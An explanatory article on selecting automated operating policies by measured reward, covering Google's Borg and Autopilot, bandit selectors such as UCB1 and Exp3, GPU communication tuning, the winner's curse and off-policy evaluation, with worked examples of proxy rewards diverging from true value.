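# Does choosing operating policies by reward achieve what operators want?

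## What does it mean to choose an operating policy by its reward?

An operating policy is a rule that determines how an automated system acts in each situation. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a household thermostat, which reads the temperature and turns on the furnace accordingly. In larger services, policies determine things like how much memory each program on a shared computer may use, which network link carries a packet of data, or how a budget is divided among advertisements. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the service and decides what it is for.

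An operator can usually think of many rules for the same job but cannot tell from reading them which will work best, so engineers often choose by measurement. The system tries several policies, computes a number called the reward for each from what it measures, and keeps the policy with the highest reward. When engineers measure something unwelcome, such as delay or expense, they call the number a cost and look for the lowest, which is equivalent to maximizing a reward with the sign reversed. *Is Intelligence the Right Direction in New OS Scheduling for Multiple Resources* (2025) describes a family of methods that divide a server among cloud services this way. They sample possible allocations, learn from the reward of each, and use the one with the highest reward, finding a workable allocation within tens of trials. The alternative is to tune by hand, but even careful hand-tuning can miss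 improvements. *Policy/mechanism separation in the Warehouse-Scale OS* (2023) cites an automatic tuner that made a memory-saving system at Google 5% more effective after experts had already spent months adjusting it.

### One case: packing jobs onto machines

Data centres are a well-documented case. A cluster is a group of machines that one program, the cluster manager, runs as a unit. Google's cluster manager is called Borg, and the median Google cluster has roughly 10,000 machines. People submit jobs made up of tasks, and each task has a limit, the most processor time and memory it may normally use. Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Autopilot* that users set high limits because a task that exceeds its memory limit may fail with an out-of-memory error. A rational user therefore asks for more than the job needs, and much of the reserved capacity sits idle.

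A cluster manager can recover the idle part by overcommitting, which means placing tasks on a machine even though their combined limits exceed its capacity. This is usually safe because tasks rarely peak at the same moment. *Take it to the Limit* (Bashir, Deng and colleagues, 2021) found that in Google's published usage records, the sum of the tasks' individual peaks was, at the median, almost 50% higher than the peak of the machine as a whole. Overcommitting too little makes the operator buy machines it does not need, but overcommitting too much makes a machine run short when many tasks need their share at once, so it has to slow or kill some of them.

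Bashir and colleagues compared four policies for deciding how tightly to pack tasks onto a machine. Each predicts the machine's peak usage and offers the remaining capacity to new tasks. The simplest, modelled on Borg's default, predicts a peak of 90% of the sum of the tasks' limits. The second adds up a high percentile of each task's past usage. The third takes the machine's average total usage and adds several standard deviations. The fourth computes both usage-based predictions and uses the higher. These four policies form the candidate set, meaning the policies open to choice. The selector is whatever chooses among them, which could be a procedure, a learning program or, as in this study, a team of engineers with a simulator.

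In simulation, the rule that added up each task's percentile saved the most, because it often predicted too low a peak. That rule would have ranked first if savings had been the whole reward. The engineers instead tuned the combined rule until its risk resembled that of Borg's default, and then compared savings. They ran the combined rule for a month on about 12,000 production machines, while another 12,000 kept the default. The default was the reference policy, meaning a trusted rule already in use. Borg had relied on it since about 2016, with no major incident in recent years. The default created more than 10% extra usable capacity. The combined rule created more than 16%, and tasks on its machines also waited less for a processor.

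Software can also do the selecting. Autopilot, the Google system that Rzadca and colleagues describe, sets the limits automatically. For each job, its machine-learning component runs many small models that each compute a candidate limit, and it periodically selects the model with the lowest past penalty to set the job's limit. The penalty is a weighted sum of how often usage went over the limit, how often it stayed under, and how often the limit changed. On average, jobs under Autopilot left 23% of their limit unused, compared with 46% for jobs whose owners set the limits.

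The operator of such a cluster wants, roughly, to serve its users well with as few machines as possible. The system can't measure this objective directly, so a reward has to be based on quantities it can measure. A measurable quantity that replaces the objective, or part of it, is a proxy. Bashir and colleagues could not accurately simulate how much a badly packed machine would slow its tasks, so they counted violations, the moments when a policy's predicted peak fell short of the peak that later came. They checked this proxy against real delays on 10,795 production machines. The rank correlation between a machine's violation rate and its near-worst wait for a processor was 0.42, and it rose to 0.95 when they averaged machines with similar rates, so the proxy is good for groups of machines but rough for single ones. It also misordered one pair of clusters. One had a lower violation rate at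 every percentile but longer waits, which the engineers attributed to its heavier load, because a wrong prediction leads more easily to a shortage on a busy machine.

The true value of a policy is how well it serves the objective, as a careful audit would score it. An audit is a slower, more expensive measurement that the operator makes on a sample and keeps out of the reward. Reward can differ from true value even when the engineers are competent, because operators seldom write down the whole objective. Autopilot's engineers tuned the weights in the cost function on recorded usage, then looked by hand at the jobs that fared unusually badly. If they considered the behaviour unacceptable, they gave those jobs more weight in the next round, so the cost function reflected that judgement only after someone had looked at the results. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts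 working with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models write and improve programs, spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the rewards that would guide the system toward valid solutions.

### Three policies and an incomplete log

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a cluster manager can run one of three packing policies, A, B and C, each tighter than the one before. Savings are the number of machines a policy frees. A failure is a task that crashes because its machine ran out of memory, and the operator would give up two machines to avoid one failure. A policy's true value is its savings minus 2 for each failure. The system uses the same formula to compute reward, but it can count only the failures that reach its log.

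| Policy | Savings | Failures | Logged failures | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| B | 16 | 2 | 2 | 16 − 4 = 12 | 16 − 4 = 12 |
| C | 22 | 9 | 3 | 22 − 6 = 16 | 22 − 18 = 4 |

When the only candidates are A and B, the selector compares their rewards, 8 and 12, and runs B. An operator who knew about every failure would have made the same choice, and an audit of the reward at this stage would find no error. Then someone adds C, which has a reward of 16 but a true value of 4, the lowest of the three, and the selector runs it. The formula and the selector have not changed, and the reward still ranks A and B correctly. But the operator is now 8 points worse off than with B and 4 worse off than with A, even though the reward has risen from 12 to 16.

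A policy's divergence is the gap between its reward and its true value. It is 0 for A and B and 12 for C, because the log missed six of C's failures, at 2 points each. If the log had missed only one, C would have a true value of 14 and would still be the right choice. With two it would tie with B, and with three or more choosing it would be a mistake. Looser packing might never produce the kind of failure the log missed, such as tasks that die and restart between two readings of the log. In that case, the log would have been complete for every policy that ran before C.

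*Leveraging Reinforcement Learning for Task Resource Allocation in Scientific Workflows* (2022) uses a reward much like this one to train a program that decides how many chunks of memory to give each task in a chain of scientific computations. A task that finishes earns −1 for each chunk it left unused, and a task that runs out of memory earns −2 for each chunk it had. A task that needs five chunks therefore earns −3 if it gets eight and −8 if it gets four. The factor of 2 is a judgement about how bad a failed run is. The formula can still rank a quick failure above a wasteful success, because the same task earns −5 if it gets ten chunks and finishes, but −4 if it gets two and fails. The program retries a failed task with more memory, so whether that ranking is right depends on how much the scientist minds waiting.

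### Three questions about one choice

Someone who asks whether a system chose the best policy may mean any of these:

1. Does the selector find the highest-reward policy in the candidate set?
2. Does the highest-reward policy also have the highest true value?
3. Do the answers stay the same as time passes?

Finding the highest-reward policy is a problem of search and measurement. Selectors are usually judged by regret, the reward lost by not running the highest-reward candidate from the start. Regret arises because a selector usually has to run a policy to learn its reward, and every trial of a poor policy loses some. The problem is easier for Autopilot than for most selectors, because once a job's usage for a period is on record, the system can compute how well every possible limit would have done, including the limits it did not set. The exception is a period in which the limit was too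 small and a task died, since nobody knows how much memory the task would have gone on to use.

Better search does not make the highest-reward policy the most valuable one. A selector that runs C from the start has zero regret. A worse selector that never tried C would stay with B, at a regret of 4 per period, but the operator would be 8 points better off. The word "optimal" tends to hide this difference between reward and value. In *Learning policies for resource allocation in business processes* (2023), a policy is optimal if no other policy scores better on a particular set of simulated runs, using a reward function that the designer chooses to suit the objective. Because nobody can check every possible policy, researchers typically compare only a few. An "optimal" policy is then the best of those compared, on those runs, by that reward. An untested policy could be better, the ranking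 could change on other runs, or the reward could fail to match what the operator values, and any of these can happen without the others.

Either answer can change over time. Rzadca and colleagues list ordinary reasons why a job's needs change: daily and weekly rhythms, a service's growing or fading popularity, new features, and updates to software and hardware. Autopilot handles these changes by choosing repeatedly, which keeps its choice up to date according to the cost function but does not update the cost function itself. Lambert and colleagues point to changes that the system itself causes. If a news service recommends whatever attracts clicks, editors may start writing clickbait headlines, and the service then chooses from different articles than the ones its designers had in mind.

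Autopilot's offline tests leave out a similar reaction. After a failure, a job's load may rise as other tasks take over the work, or fall as users give up, and one cannot tell which from recorded usage. Rzadca and colleagues did not think this mattered in practice, because such events are fairly rare and they monitor the live system, where frequent out-of-memory errors are easy to spot. That is a fair defence for a system that records its failures, but it would not help the operator running policy C.

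### Choosing a policy and training one

Reinforcement learning also uses reward to produce a policy, but it does not start from a list. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent with one policy, a function that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The agent adjusts this policy with experience to gain more reward over time, whereas a selector choosing among A, B and C changes none of them and decides only which one runs. An operator can read each rule on a short list beforehand, try it in a simulator, or remove it, but training passes through a great many policies that nobody has written down. Both procedures go by reward because the program has no other measure of whether one policy, or one adjustment, is better than another. The textbook section *Evolutionary Algorithms* treats reinforcement learning as the optimisation problem of selecting the policy with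 the highest expected reward, and it evaluates a policy by running it a number of times. Seen this way, a trained policy is the winner among a very large number of candidates. Training could therefore reach C from B by small steps, each with slightly more reward than the last, without anyone having proposed C.

Some systems lie in between. AlphaEvolve has language models write candidate programs, scores each one automatically, and uses the scores to choose which programs the next round builds on. The candidates are new, but each is a finished piece of code that a person can read. One such program is a short rule that helps Borg, Google's cluster manager, schedule work. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), it had been in production for over a year and was recovering an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

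## How does a system pick the policy with the highest reward?

The method depends on how much the system learns from each round of operation. Sometimes the records from one round are enough to work out the reward every candidate policy would have earned. More often the system learns the reward of only the policy it ran, so it has to run the others to learn theirs. The candidates may also change during the comparison.

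### Scoring every candidate on the same history

Autopilot, the Google system that sets limits on tasks' memory and processor time, can score every candidate. Google's monitoring system typically samples each task's usage every second and groups every five minutes of samples into a histogram, which counts the samples in each band of usage. For memory, it keeps only each task's peak, because a task that runs out of memory may die, while one short of processor time just slows down.

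The candidates are the many small models that Autopilot runs for each job. As Rzadca and colleagues explain, these differ in how fast they forget old usage and in the safety margin they add at the end. Each model goes through all the possible limits and works out three penalties for each one:

- The overrun penalty is the number of samples above the limit. Overruns delay queries and can drive users away.
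- The underrun penalty is the number of samples below the limit. It represents the machines, electricity and staff that an oversized reservation ties up.
- The change penalty is 1 if the limit differs from the model's previous one and 0 if it does not. A task whose limit changes may no longer fit on its machine, and the cluster manager then has to evict something.

The model averages the overrun and underrun counts with those from earlier periods, multiplies each penalty by a weight, and picks the limit with the lowest sum. It then adds its safety margin.

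Suppose a model compares two limits for a job with 100 recorded samples. The loose limit lies above every sample, so it has 0 overruns and 100 underruns. The tight limit has 5 overruns and 95 underruns. With an underrun weight of 1, an overrun weight of w and no change penalty, the total penalty is 100 for the loose limit and 95 + 5w for the tight one. The model picks the limit with the lower total. The tight limit's total is 97.5 at w = 0.5 and 110 at w = 3, so the model switches from the tight limit to the loose one when w passes 1. Every sample is either over or under the limit, so the same threshold applies to any two limits, and the engineers' choice of weights largely determines which one the model picks.

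The published formula counts the samples above and below a limit but doesn't measure how far they are from it. A limit of ten times the job's peak therefore has the same 0 overruns and 100 underruns as a limit just above the peak. The system needs something besides these counts to favour the smaller limit, such as a rule that picks the lowest of several tied limits.

Each model now has a proposed limit, and Autopilot has to choose a model. It keeps a running average of each model's penalties, which is d times the latest penalty plus (1 − d) times the old average, where d is a number between 0 and 1. If d is 0.1 and the current model has an average of 20, a bad period with a penalty of 50 raises its average to 5 + 18 = 23. A second model with a steady average of 22 now has the lower average, but Autopilot also adds a penalty for switching models and another for changing the limit. If these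 add up to 2, the second model's total is 24 and Autopilot keeps the current model. The added penalties prevent a single bad period from causing a switch that the next period would reverse.

Rzadca and colleagues compare this to the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler facing a row of slot machines learns the payout of only the one he plays. Autopilot can nearly always work out how a limit it did not set would have performed, so it never needs to run a limit that looks bad just to learn about it. Processor histograms have about 400 bands, so a system that had to try each limit for one five-minute period would need 33 hours and would slow the job down in many of those periods.

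To measure the results, Rzadca and colleagues sampled 5,000 long-running jobs from each of four groups. In two groups, the jobs' owners set memory limits by hand, using hard limits in one and soft limits in the other. The system kills a task as soon as it exceeds a hard limit, but kills a task over a soft limit only if the machine is running short of memory. In the other two groups, Autopilot set the limits, using the machine-learning method described above in one and a simpler moving-window method in the other. The moving-window method applies a fixed formula to recent usage, such as the 98th percentile plus 10–15%.

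| How the memory limit was set | Average share of the limit left unused | Out-of-memory errors per task per day |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, hard limit | 60% | 0.069 |
| By hand, soft limit | 46% | 0.019 |
| Autopilot, moving window | 31% | 0.002 |
| Autopilot, machine learning | 23% | 0.013 |

Machine learning left the least memory unused, but it caused over six times as many errors as the moving window. Rzadca and colleagues consider this intended, because the method accepts an occasional failure in jobs that can tolerate one. Among jobs with at least one error in the month, 46% of those under machine learning had exactly one, against 28% under the moving window. Machine learning also had fewer days on which errors hit a large part of a job. An operator who compared only the number of errors would still choose the moving window. Rzadca and colleagues also point out that a limit of 0 would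 beat every method if unused memory were the only measure.

The comparison is observational, so jobs were not assigned to groups at random. The team ran randomised tests on small groups, but moving a large production job to Autopilot required its owner's consent. Some jobs may have had manual limits because Autopilot had handled them badly, which would make Autopilot look better than it is. To check, the team also followed 500 jobs that switched in the same month. Their average unused share fell from 75% to 20%, and the number of job-days with an out-of-memory error fell from 348 to 48. This sample includes only jobs that switched successfully, but Rzadca and colleagues say nearly all did, so the bias is probably small.

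They also describe how a new method reaches production. It first runs on recorded usage, then alongside the live system, where engineers log its recommendations without acting on them. Next it sets real limits for a small fraction of users in one cluster, and then it rolls out cluster by cluster, with pauses between. In the first two stages the engineers look closely at the jobs that fared worst, as they do when tuning the weights. In these outliers the engineers have found programming errors and unintended consequences that averages could have hidden.

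By 2020, jobs under Autopilot accounted for over 48% of Google's total resource usage. Some teams made part of the decision with their own methods, often because they knew of a better signal than past usage. Within three months of Google allowing this, these methods were managing 13% of its resources. According to *SAIR* (2026), which presents an autoscaler with a language model as its control policy, Autopilot has the drawback of needing extensive data. Rzadca and colleagues' figures partly support this, since jobs less than a day old had much more unused memory than long-established ones, and even two-week-old jobs had more. FIRM and AWARE, two later systems that *SAIR* describes, use reinforcement learning and need thousands of offline training episodes. The industry standard is still a simpler tool, the horizontal autoscaler in Kubernetes, which adds or removes copies of a task.

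### When only the chosen policy's reward is visible

Many services cannot reconstruct what their other policies would have earned. If a network sends a packet along one route, nobody knows exactly how long the other route would have taken. The selector then faces a true bandit problem, in which it has to divide its rounds between exploring (running policies it knows little about) and exploiting (running the one that looks best).

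UCB1 (upper confidence bound) is a standard method for finding the policy with the highest reward. For each policy, it computes an index equal to the average reward so far plus √(2 ln N / n), where N is the total number of rounds and n is the number in which that policy ran. The added term allows for uncertainty and shrinks as the policy accumulates trials. UCB1 runs the policy with the highest index, then updates the figures. Rewards should lie between 0 and 1, so the example below divides the rewards of packing policies A, B and C by 20. It shows the state after 100 rounds.

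| Policy | Trials | Average reward | Allowance | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.4 | 0.960 | 1.360 |
| B | 60 | 0.6 | 0.392 | 0.992 |
| C | 30 | 0.8 | 0.554 | 1.354 |

UCB1 runs A next, even though A has the lowest average, because after ten trials A's true average could still be higher than the observed one. If A earns 0.4 again, its index falls to 1.316 and C runs in the following round. Engineers can reduce this exploration by multiplying the allowance by a constant below 1. With a constant of 0.093, the indices would be 0.489 for A, 0.636 for B and 0.852 for C, so C would run next. A small constant spends fewer rounds on worse policies, but the selector can stay for a long time with a policy that was only lucky early on.

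Exp3 chooses at random and adjusts the odds after each result. Clipper, a system for serving predictions from several trained models at once (Crankshaw, Wang and colleagues, 2016), uses Exp3 to decide which model answers each query. Every model starts with a weight of 1, and its probability of being chosen is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. After each answer, Clipper computes a loss L between 0 and 1, where 0 is best. It then multiplies the chosen model's weight by exp(−ηL/p), where p is the probability with which it chose that model and η is a constant that sets how quickly Clipper reacts.

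In the packing example, η = 0.1, loss is 1 minus the average reward, and each of the three policies starts with a one-in-three chance of being drawn. If the selector draws C, whose loss is 0.2, C's weight falls from 1 to 0.94. If it draws A, whose loss is 0.6, A's weight falls to 0.84. Every draw lowers the chosen policy's weight, but over many rounds A's weight shrinks relative to C's. Dividing by p corrects for how often the selector tries each policy. If a policy runs in one round out of ten, its loss is multiplied by ten when it does run, so on average its loss counts as if it had run every round.

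Crankshaw and colleagues tested what happens when the best candidate fails. They trained five image-recognition models and simulated 20,000 queries, with the correct answer available immediately after each one. After 5,000 queries they made the best model much worse, and after 10,000 they restored it. Exp3 moved queries to the other models and then gradually moved them back. Its overall error rate was lower than that of any single model used throughout. Having the correct answers immediately made the test favourable to Exp3, because a real service may get feedback late or only indirectly, for example from whether a user clicks on a suggested image.

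Clipper can also avoid the bandit problem by getting more feedback. Its other selector, Exp4, runs all the models on every query, combines their answers, and adjusts each model's weight according to its own error. Every query then uses as much computation as all the models together.

### Measured delay as the reward

When many graphics processors (GPUs) train one AI model, they must repeatedly combine their results, for example by adding up a number that each GPU holds. NCCL, Nvidia's library for such operations, can carry out each one with several combinations of algorithm and protocol. By default, it picks the combination that a formula predicts will be fastest, and it never checks the prediction against the time the operation took.

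*NCCL-BOT* (Shteingart, Sapio et al., 2026) added that check. Its selector runs a separate bandit for each combination of operation type, number of GPUs and message size. The reward is the fastest predicted time divided by the measured time, so a reward of 1 means that the operation matched the fastest time the formula predicted. The selector also removes options whose predicted time is more than twice the best, and it takes the bandit's starting estimates from the formula. The main version uses UCB1 with the allowance multiplied by 0.093.

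The first test replayed recorded timings. NCCL was forced to use each option in turn, and each option was timed 100 times, so that a selector could draw on the timings as if it were running live. The selector was tuned on groups of 4 and 8 machines and tested mostly on groups of 16 and 32. The formula picked the fastest option in about 80% of contexts, but a few of its choices were badly wrong. It lost more than 10% of the speed in 19 of the 154 test contexts, and its loss averaged 6.1%. UCB1 lost more than 10% in only one context, and its loss averaged 1.6%.

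In most individual contexts, though, the bandit did not improve on the formula. UCB1 did better in 16% of them and the formula alone in 40%. When the formula is already right, exploring only wastes time, and UCB1's median loss was about 1%. A conventional machine-learning model, trained once on the smaller groups and then left unchanged, had an average loss of 1.4%, close to UCB1's, though it lost more than 10% in seven contexts. The starting estimates also helped, since a separately tuned version of UCB1 without them had an average loss of 4.8%.

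The gains also varied with the hardware. On newer Nvidia machines, with the same settings, UCB1 reduced the formula's worst losses. The number of contexts that lost more than 10% fell from 16 to 8 in one network configuration but rose from 10 to 13 in the other, where the average loss also rose. Live tests covered two sets of machines, with one run per method. The methods that kept adapting raised average data throughput to between 1.18 and 1.24 times that of unmodified NCCL on one set, but lowered it to between 0.94 and 0.99 times on the other. On both sets, messages under one mebibyte (about a million bytes) were slower than without the selector. On the first set, the cause was the overhead of timing operations and keeping the GPUs' records in step. Shteingart and colleagues do not claim a net gain in a working system.

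The results depend heavily on what the reward includes. One of the algorithms stalls for about six seconds the first time a job uses it, and the replay counted almost none of that time. Counting the stall once for every context reversed the order, with average losses of 1,210% for UCB1, 546% for the formula and 61% for the model trained once. This overstates the delay, because a group of GPUs stalls only once. With the stall counted once per group size, and each context used 1,000 times, UCB1 lost just under 2% and the formula 4.1%.

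The form of the reward can also affect which option is chosen. The selector maximises the average of 1 divided by time, while the evaluation ranks options by average time. An option that takes 1 or 3 milliseconds with equal chance averages 2, so it is slower than one that always takes 1.8. But its average of 1/time is 0.67 against 0.56, so the selector would choose it. Here, the two measures had different winners in only two of 306 contexts, and the gap was at most 0.3%.

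### Choosing a rule for each situation

Using a separate bandit for each context works in NCCL because training jobs keep returning to the same few contexts. In one recorded job, 719 operations fell into nine contexts. A factory floor is rarely in exactly the same state twice, so a selector there has to apply what it learned in one state to similar ones.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DSevolve*, do this for a simulated workshop where new orders arrive, machines break down and jobs take longer or shorter than planned. The candidates are 400 scheduling rules that a language model wrote in advance. Each rule scores every possible pairing of a waiting operation with a machine, and the workshop starts the pairing with the lowest score. The team kept rules that behaved differently so that the selector would have distinct options to choose from.

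They then trained a neural network to choose among the rules. For each of many sampled workshop states, they simulated all 400 rules to the end and recorded the makespan, the time at which the last job finishes. As in Autopilot, every candidate is scored on the same case, but here the scores come from a simulator. The network receives 22 numbers describing a state and learns to rank the rules. In use, it picks a rule at the start and again after every new order or breakdown, taking a little over a second each time.

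On 320 test cases larger than those used in training, switching between rules gave an average makespan of 5,296.75, compared with 5,396.52 for always using the rule that had done best in training. Switching shortened the makespan by a little under 2% on average and gave the shorter makespan in 72% of cases. Simple traditional rules, such as starting the shortest job first, averaged around 7,500 or more, so most of the improvement over them came from having better rules to choose from. Simulating the network's top five choices before each decision lowered the average to 5,101.83, a bigger gain than switching rules had produced, but added about two-thirds of a second to each decision.

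The selector does not learn from the workshop while in use. If a real workshop differed from the simulation in a way that favoured other rules, the network would keep making the same choices until someone retrained it. A bandit would eventually adapt, but only after running bad schedules in a real workshop.

### Regret

When the candidates do not change, a selector's regret after T rounds is

Regret(T) = T × μ* − (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ_T)

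where μ* is the average reward of the best candidate and μ_t is the average reward of the candidate that ran in round t. In the UCB1 example, in the original units, the best candidate is C with 16. The selector ran A ten times at 8, B sixty times at 12 and C thirty times at 16, for a total of 1,280. Running C throughout would have earned 1,600, so the regret is 320, or 3.2 per round.

Any selector that explores has some regret, so the useful measure is how fast regret grows with the number of rounds, T. If it grows in proportion to T, the selector is still making mistakes at the same rate as at the beginning. If it grows in proportion to √T, four times as many rounds only double the regret and halve the average loss per round.

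### Candidates that are still learning

UCB1 assumes that each candidate's average reward is fixed. This assumption fails when the candidates are reinforcement-learning agents that improve with practice. An agent that does badly at first may end up the best, but it gets practice only when the selector runs it. Afshar and Pacchiano (2025), in *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection*, study D³RB, a selector for such agents. They measure an agent's regret against the best policy that this kind of agent could learn, so the benchmark stays fixed while the agents improve.

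D³RB keeps an estimate d for each agent of how fast its regret grows, and every agent starts with the same small value. A round works as follows:

1. For each agent, the selector multiplies d by the square root of the number of rounds that agent has run. It runs the agent with the lowest result.
2. The agent acts for one episode, collects a reward and updates its own policy.
3. The selector compares the agent's average reward with the best average among all the agents. It allows for chance and for the regret that the current d would permit. If the agent still falls short, d was too optimistic, and the selector doubles it.

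Doubling an agent's d raises its result in step 1, so the selector runs it less often. If one agent has d = 1 and another has d = 2, their results are equal when the first has run four times as often, so the first settles at 80% of the rounds and the second at 20%. The weaker agent still gets some rounds, so it can recover if it improves.

Afshar and Pacchiano tested this on agents learning to play Atari games, with neural networks of three sizes as the candidates. The selector D³RB did about as well as the best network trained alone. It gave that network the most rounds in all four games, though in one the margin was only 41% to 40%. The worst network failed in almost every game but still received between 19% and 28% of the rounds. In another test, the candidates were five agents that learned simulated robot tasks at different speeds. A UCB selector did best early on, then stopped improving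 because it had committed to the agent that was ahead at the start. Each result is an average of only three runs.

A selector can also protect against bad luck in training. Suppose an agent's training fails 30% of the time, depending on its random starting point. The chance that four independent copies all fail is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. A selector that runs all four needs only one good copy, because it can shift rounds toward whichever succeeds, although it uses some rounds on the failures before it can identify them.

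### What a regret guarantee promises

D³RB comes with a mathematical guarantee. With high probability, its total regret after T rounds is at most a constant times

d* × M × √T + (d*)² × √(M × T)

where M is the number of agents and d* measures how fast regret grows for the best of them. The selector does not have to know in advance which agent that is. Its loss per round shrinks as T grows, provided that d* stays bounded.

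The first part of the bound grows in proportion to M, so each extra candidate weakens the guarantee. Afshar and Pacchiano call this a barrier to using the method with many agents. If even the best agent stays a fixed distance below the best possible policy, d* keeps growing and the bound becomes useless. The guarantee also covers only the algorithm in the proof. Shteingart and colleagues note that the theory for textbook UCB1 does not apply to their version, because they changed its exploration constant, its starting estimates and the way it averages rewards.

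Every quantity in the bound comes from the reward. The proof requires the observed rewards to stay close to their averages, but it places no condition on what the reward measures. The theorem therefore holds whether the reward counts all of the failures or leaves some out. A guarantee of low regret means only that the selector will do nearly as well as the best candidate by that reward. Counting the unlogged failures, the 100 rounds of the UCB1 example had a total true value of 920. A selector with no regret would have run C every time, for a total true value of 400.

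## If the reward is right, is the highest-scoring policy the best one?

Even if the reward matches the operator's objective on average, individual measurements vary. A packing policy may score well because it ran in a quiet week, or badly because several large jobs landed on its machines at once. The highest score is often partly due to luck, so it tends to overstate the policy's true value. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

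### How luck gets into the winning score

Each reading is the policy's true value plus an error, and the errors average zero. Suppose ten policies all have a true value of 12, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3. The highest of the ten readings falls below 12 only if all ten errors are negative, which happens about once in a thousand comparisons. On average, the highest reading is

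12 + 3 × m

where m is the average of the largest of ten draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The value of m grows with the number of policies.

| Policies compared | m | Average top reading | True value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12.0 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 13.7 | 12 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 16.6 | 12 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 19.5 | 12 |

The bias appears because the selector takes the highest reading. A lucky error can put a policy in first place and so become part of the result, while an unlucky error moves a policy down the ranking, where its reading is less likely to be used. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, show that for two equally good policies whose errors have standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the higher reading exceeds the true value by √((s₁² + s₂²)/(2π)) on average. When both standard deviations are 3, the average excess is 1.7, as in the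 table. Averaging n independent readings divides the standard deviation by √n, so averaging a hundred readings of each of the ten policies would lower the average top score from 16.6 to about 12.5.

Ordinary confidence intervals do not allow for this. Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Inference on the Best Policies with Many Covariates*, simulated experiments in which no policy had any effect. As they added candidates, the usual 95% intervals for the leading policies contained the true effect less and less often. They also reanalysed a fundraising experiment in which the second-best policy asked donors for 25% more than their largest earlier gift. Correcting for selection reduced this policy's estimated effect only slightly, but the data no longer gave enough evidence that it worked.

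### The least-measured candidate

Candidate policies seldom get equal amounts of measurement. Suppose ten policies are again worth 12 each, but nine have measurement errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the tenth, which has run for less time, has errors with a standard deviation of 3. The tenth policy gets the top reading about 31% of the time, compared with 10% if all the errors had the same standard deviation. It produces very high and very low readings more often than the others, and only the high ones affect which policy is chosen.

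A noisier score can also help a worse policy win. A policy worth 10 scores higher than a rival worth 12 about 8% of the time if the errors in both scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the worse policy's error has a standard deviation of 3, it wins 26% of the time. New candidates often benefit because they have usually run the least. A bandit method such as UCB1 tends to correct a lucky start because it runs the leading policy again and the average falls, whereas a single comparison does not rerun the winner.

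### When only the choice matters

An inflated score does not always mean a bad choice. Suppose policy P is worth 14 and policy Q is worth 12, but they score 13 and 17, so the selector picks Q. The winning score is 5 above Q's true value and 3 above the true value of P, the best policy, and the operator loses 2 by running Q instead of P. Berman and colleagues show that the winner's overestimate (here 5) always equals the sum of the other two amounts (3 and 2). An operator who has to pick one of the candidates cares only about the loss of 2, and lowering the winner's score afterwards does not reduce it.

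Some corrections even increase the loss. For two policies whose true values differ by D, the average loss is

D × Φ(−D/s)

where s is the standard deviation of the difference between their average readings, and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below x. For P and Q, D is 2. With four readings of each policy, s is 2.1, so the selector picks the wrong one 17% of the time and loses 0.35 on average. Sample splitting, a common correction, uses half the data to choose the winner and the other half to estimate its value. The estimate is then unbiased, but the choice depends on two readings of each policy instead of four. The selector picks wrongly 25% of the time, and the average loss rises to 0.5.

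Berman and colleagues also simulated tests modelled on Optimizely, a platform for comparing versions of web pages, with 5,700 visitors and between two and ten versions. Picking the highest uncorrected average gave the lowest regret for every number of versions. The visitors were evenly divided, so no version had a better chance of being picked because it was measured less.

The score itself matters when the operator uses it to decide whether to switch at all. Suppose the reference policy is known to be worth 12 and the act of switching loses 2. If ten new candidates are also worth 12 each, their highest measured score averages 16.6, so switching appears to give a net gain of 2.6 when it actually gives a net loss of 2.

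### Judging a policy from another policy's records

An operator may not want to run an untried policy just to measure its reward. Off-policy evaluation estimates that reward from data the system gathered under a different policy. Autopilot can nearly always do this directly, but most systems record only the outcome of the action they took.

A plain average of those records can mislead, because the old policy decided which cases got which action. Suppose a cluster manager's old policy packs small jobs tightly with probability 0.8 and large jobs tightly with probability 0.2. Tight packing earns 10 for a small job and 2 for a large one. Out of 100 small and 100 large jobs, the old policy packs 80 small and 20 large ones tightly, and the average reward for those 100 jobs is 8.4. A new policy that packs every job tightly would average only 6, because half of its jobs would be large.

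Inverse propensity weighting (IPW) corrects for the old policy's habits. A propensity is the probability with which the old policy took an action. The estimated value of the new policy is

V = (1/N) × Σ (p_new / p_old) × r

where the sum covers all N recorded decisions, r is the reward of each, and p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the new and old policies take the recorded action in that case. In the example, loosely packed jobs have a weight of 0, because the new policy never packs loosely. Tightly packed small jobs have a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and large ones 1/0.2 = 5. The estimate is (80 × 1.25 × 10 + 20 × 5 × 2)/200 = 6, which is correct.

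The method is unreliable when the old policy rarely took the new policy's actions. If the old policy packed large jobs tightly only 1% of the time, each of those records would have a weight of 100, and a log of 1,000 large jobs would contain about ten of them. That number typically varies by about three by chance, which moves the estimate for large jobs by roughly 30% even if all the tightly packed jobs earned the same reward. If the old policy never packed large jobs tightly, the log has no records to weight.

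*SAYER* (Lécuyer, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes such a case in Microsoft's Azure cloud. When a machine stops responding, a policy decides how many minutes to wait, from one to ten, before rebooting it. A policy that never waits more than three minutes produces no data for judging a four-minute wait. For two months, Azure had always waited ten minutes, which also reveals the result of every shorter wait, so the team could calculate a candidate policy's true cost. They then estimated the same cost using only the partial data that a later policy would have left. The estimate was 9% too high, and adding more data of the same kind did not remove the error. Biased records can therefore also make an operator reject a good policy.

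The remedy is for the running policy to choose at random some of the time and record the probability of each choice. Azure was waiting the full ten minutes in 35% of cases for this reason. SAYER learns more from each random choice by also using the outcomes that the choice reveals indirectly. Suppose the policy picks each of the ten waits with equal probability and a machine is still down after five minutes. The policy chooses a five-minute wait only 10% of the time, but 60% of the time it waits at least five minutes, which reveals the outcome of a five-minute wait. The record therefore gets a weight of 1.67 instead of 10.

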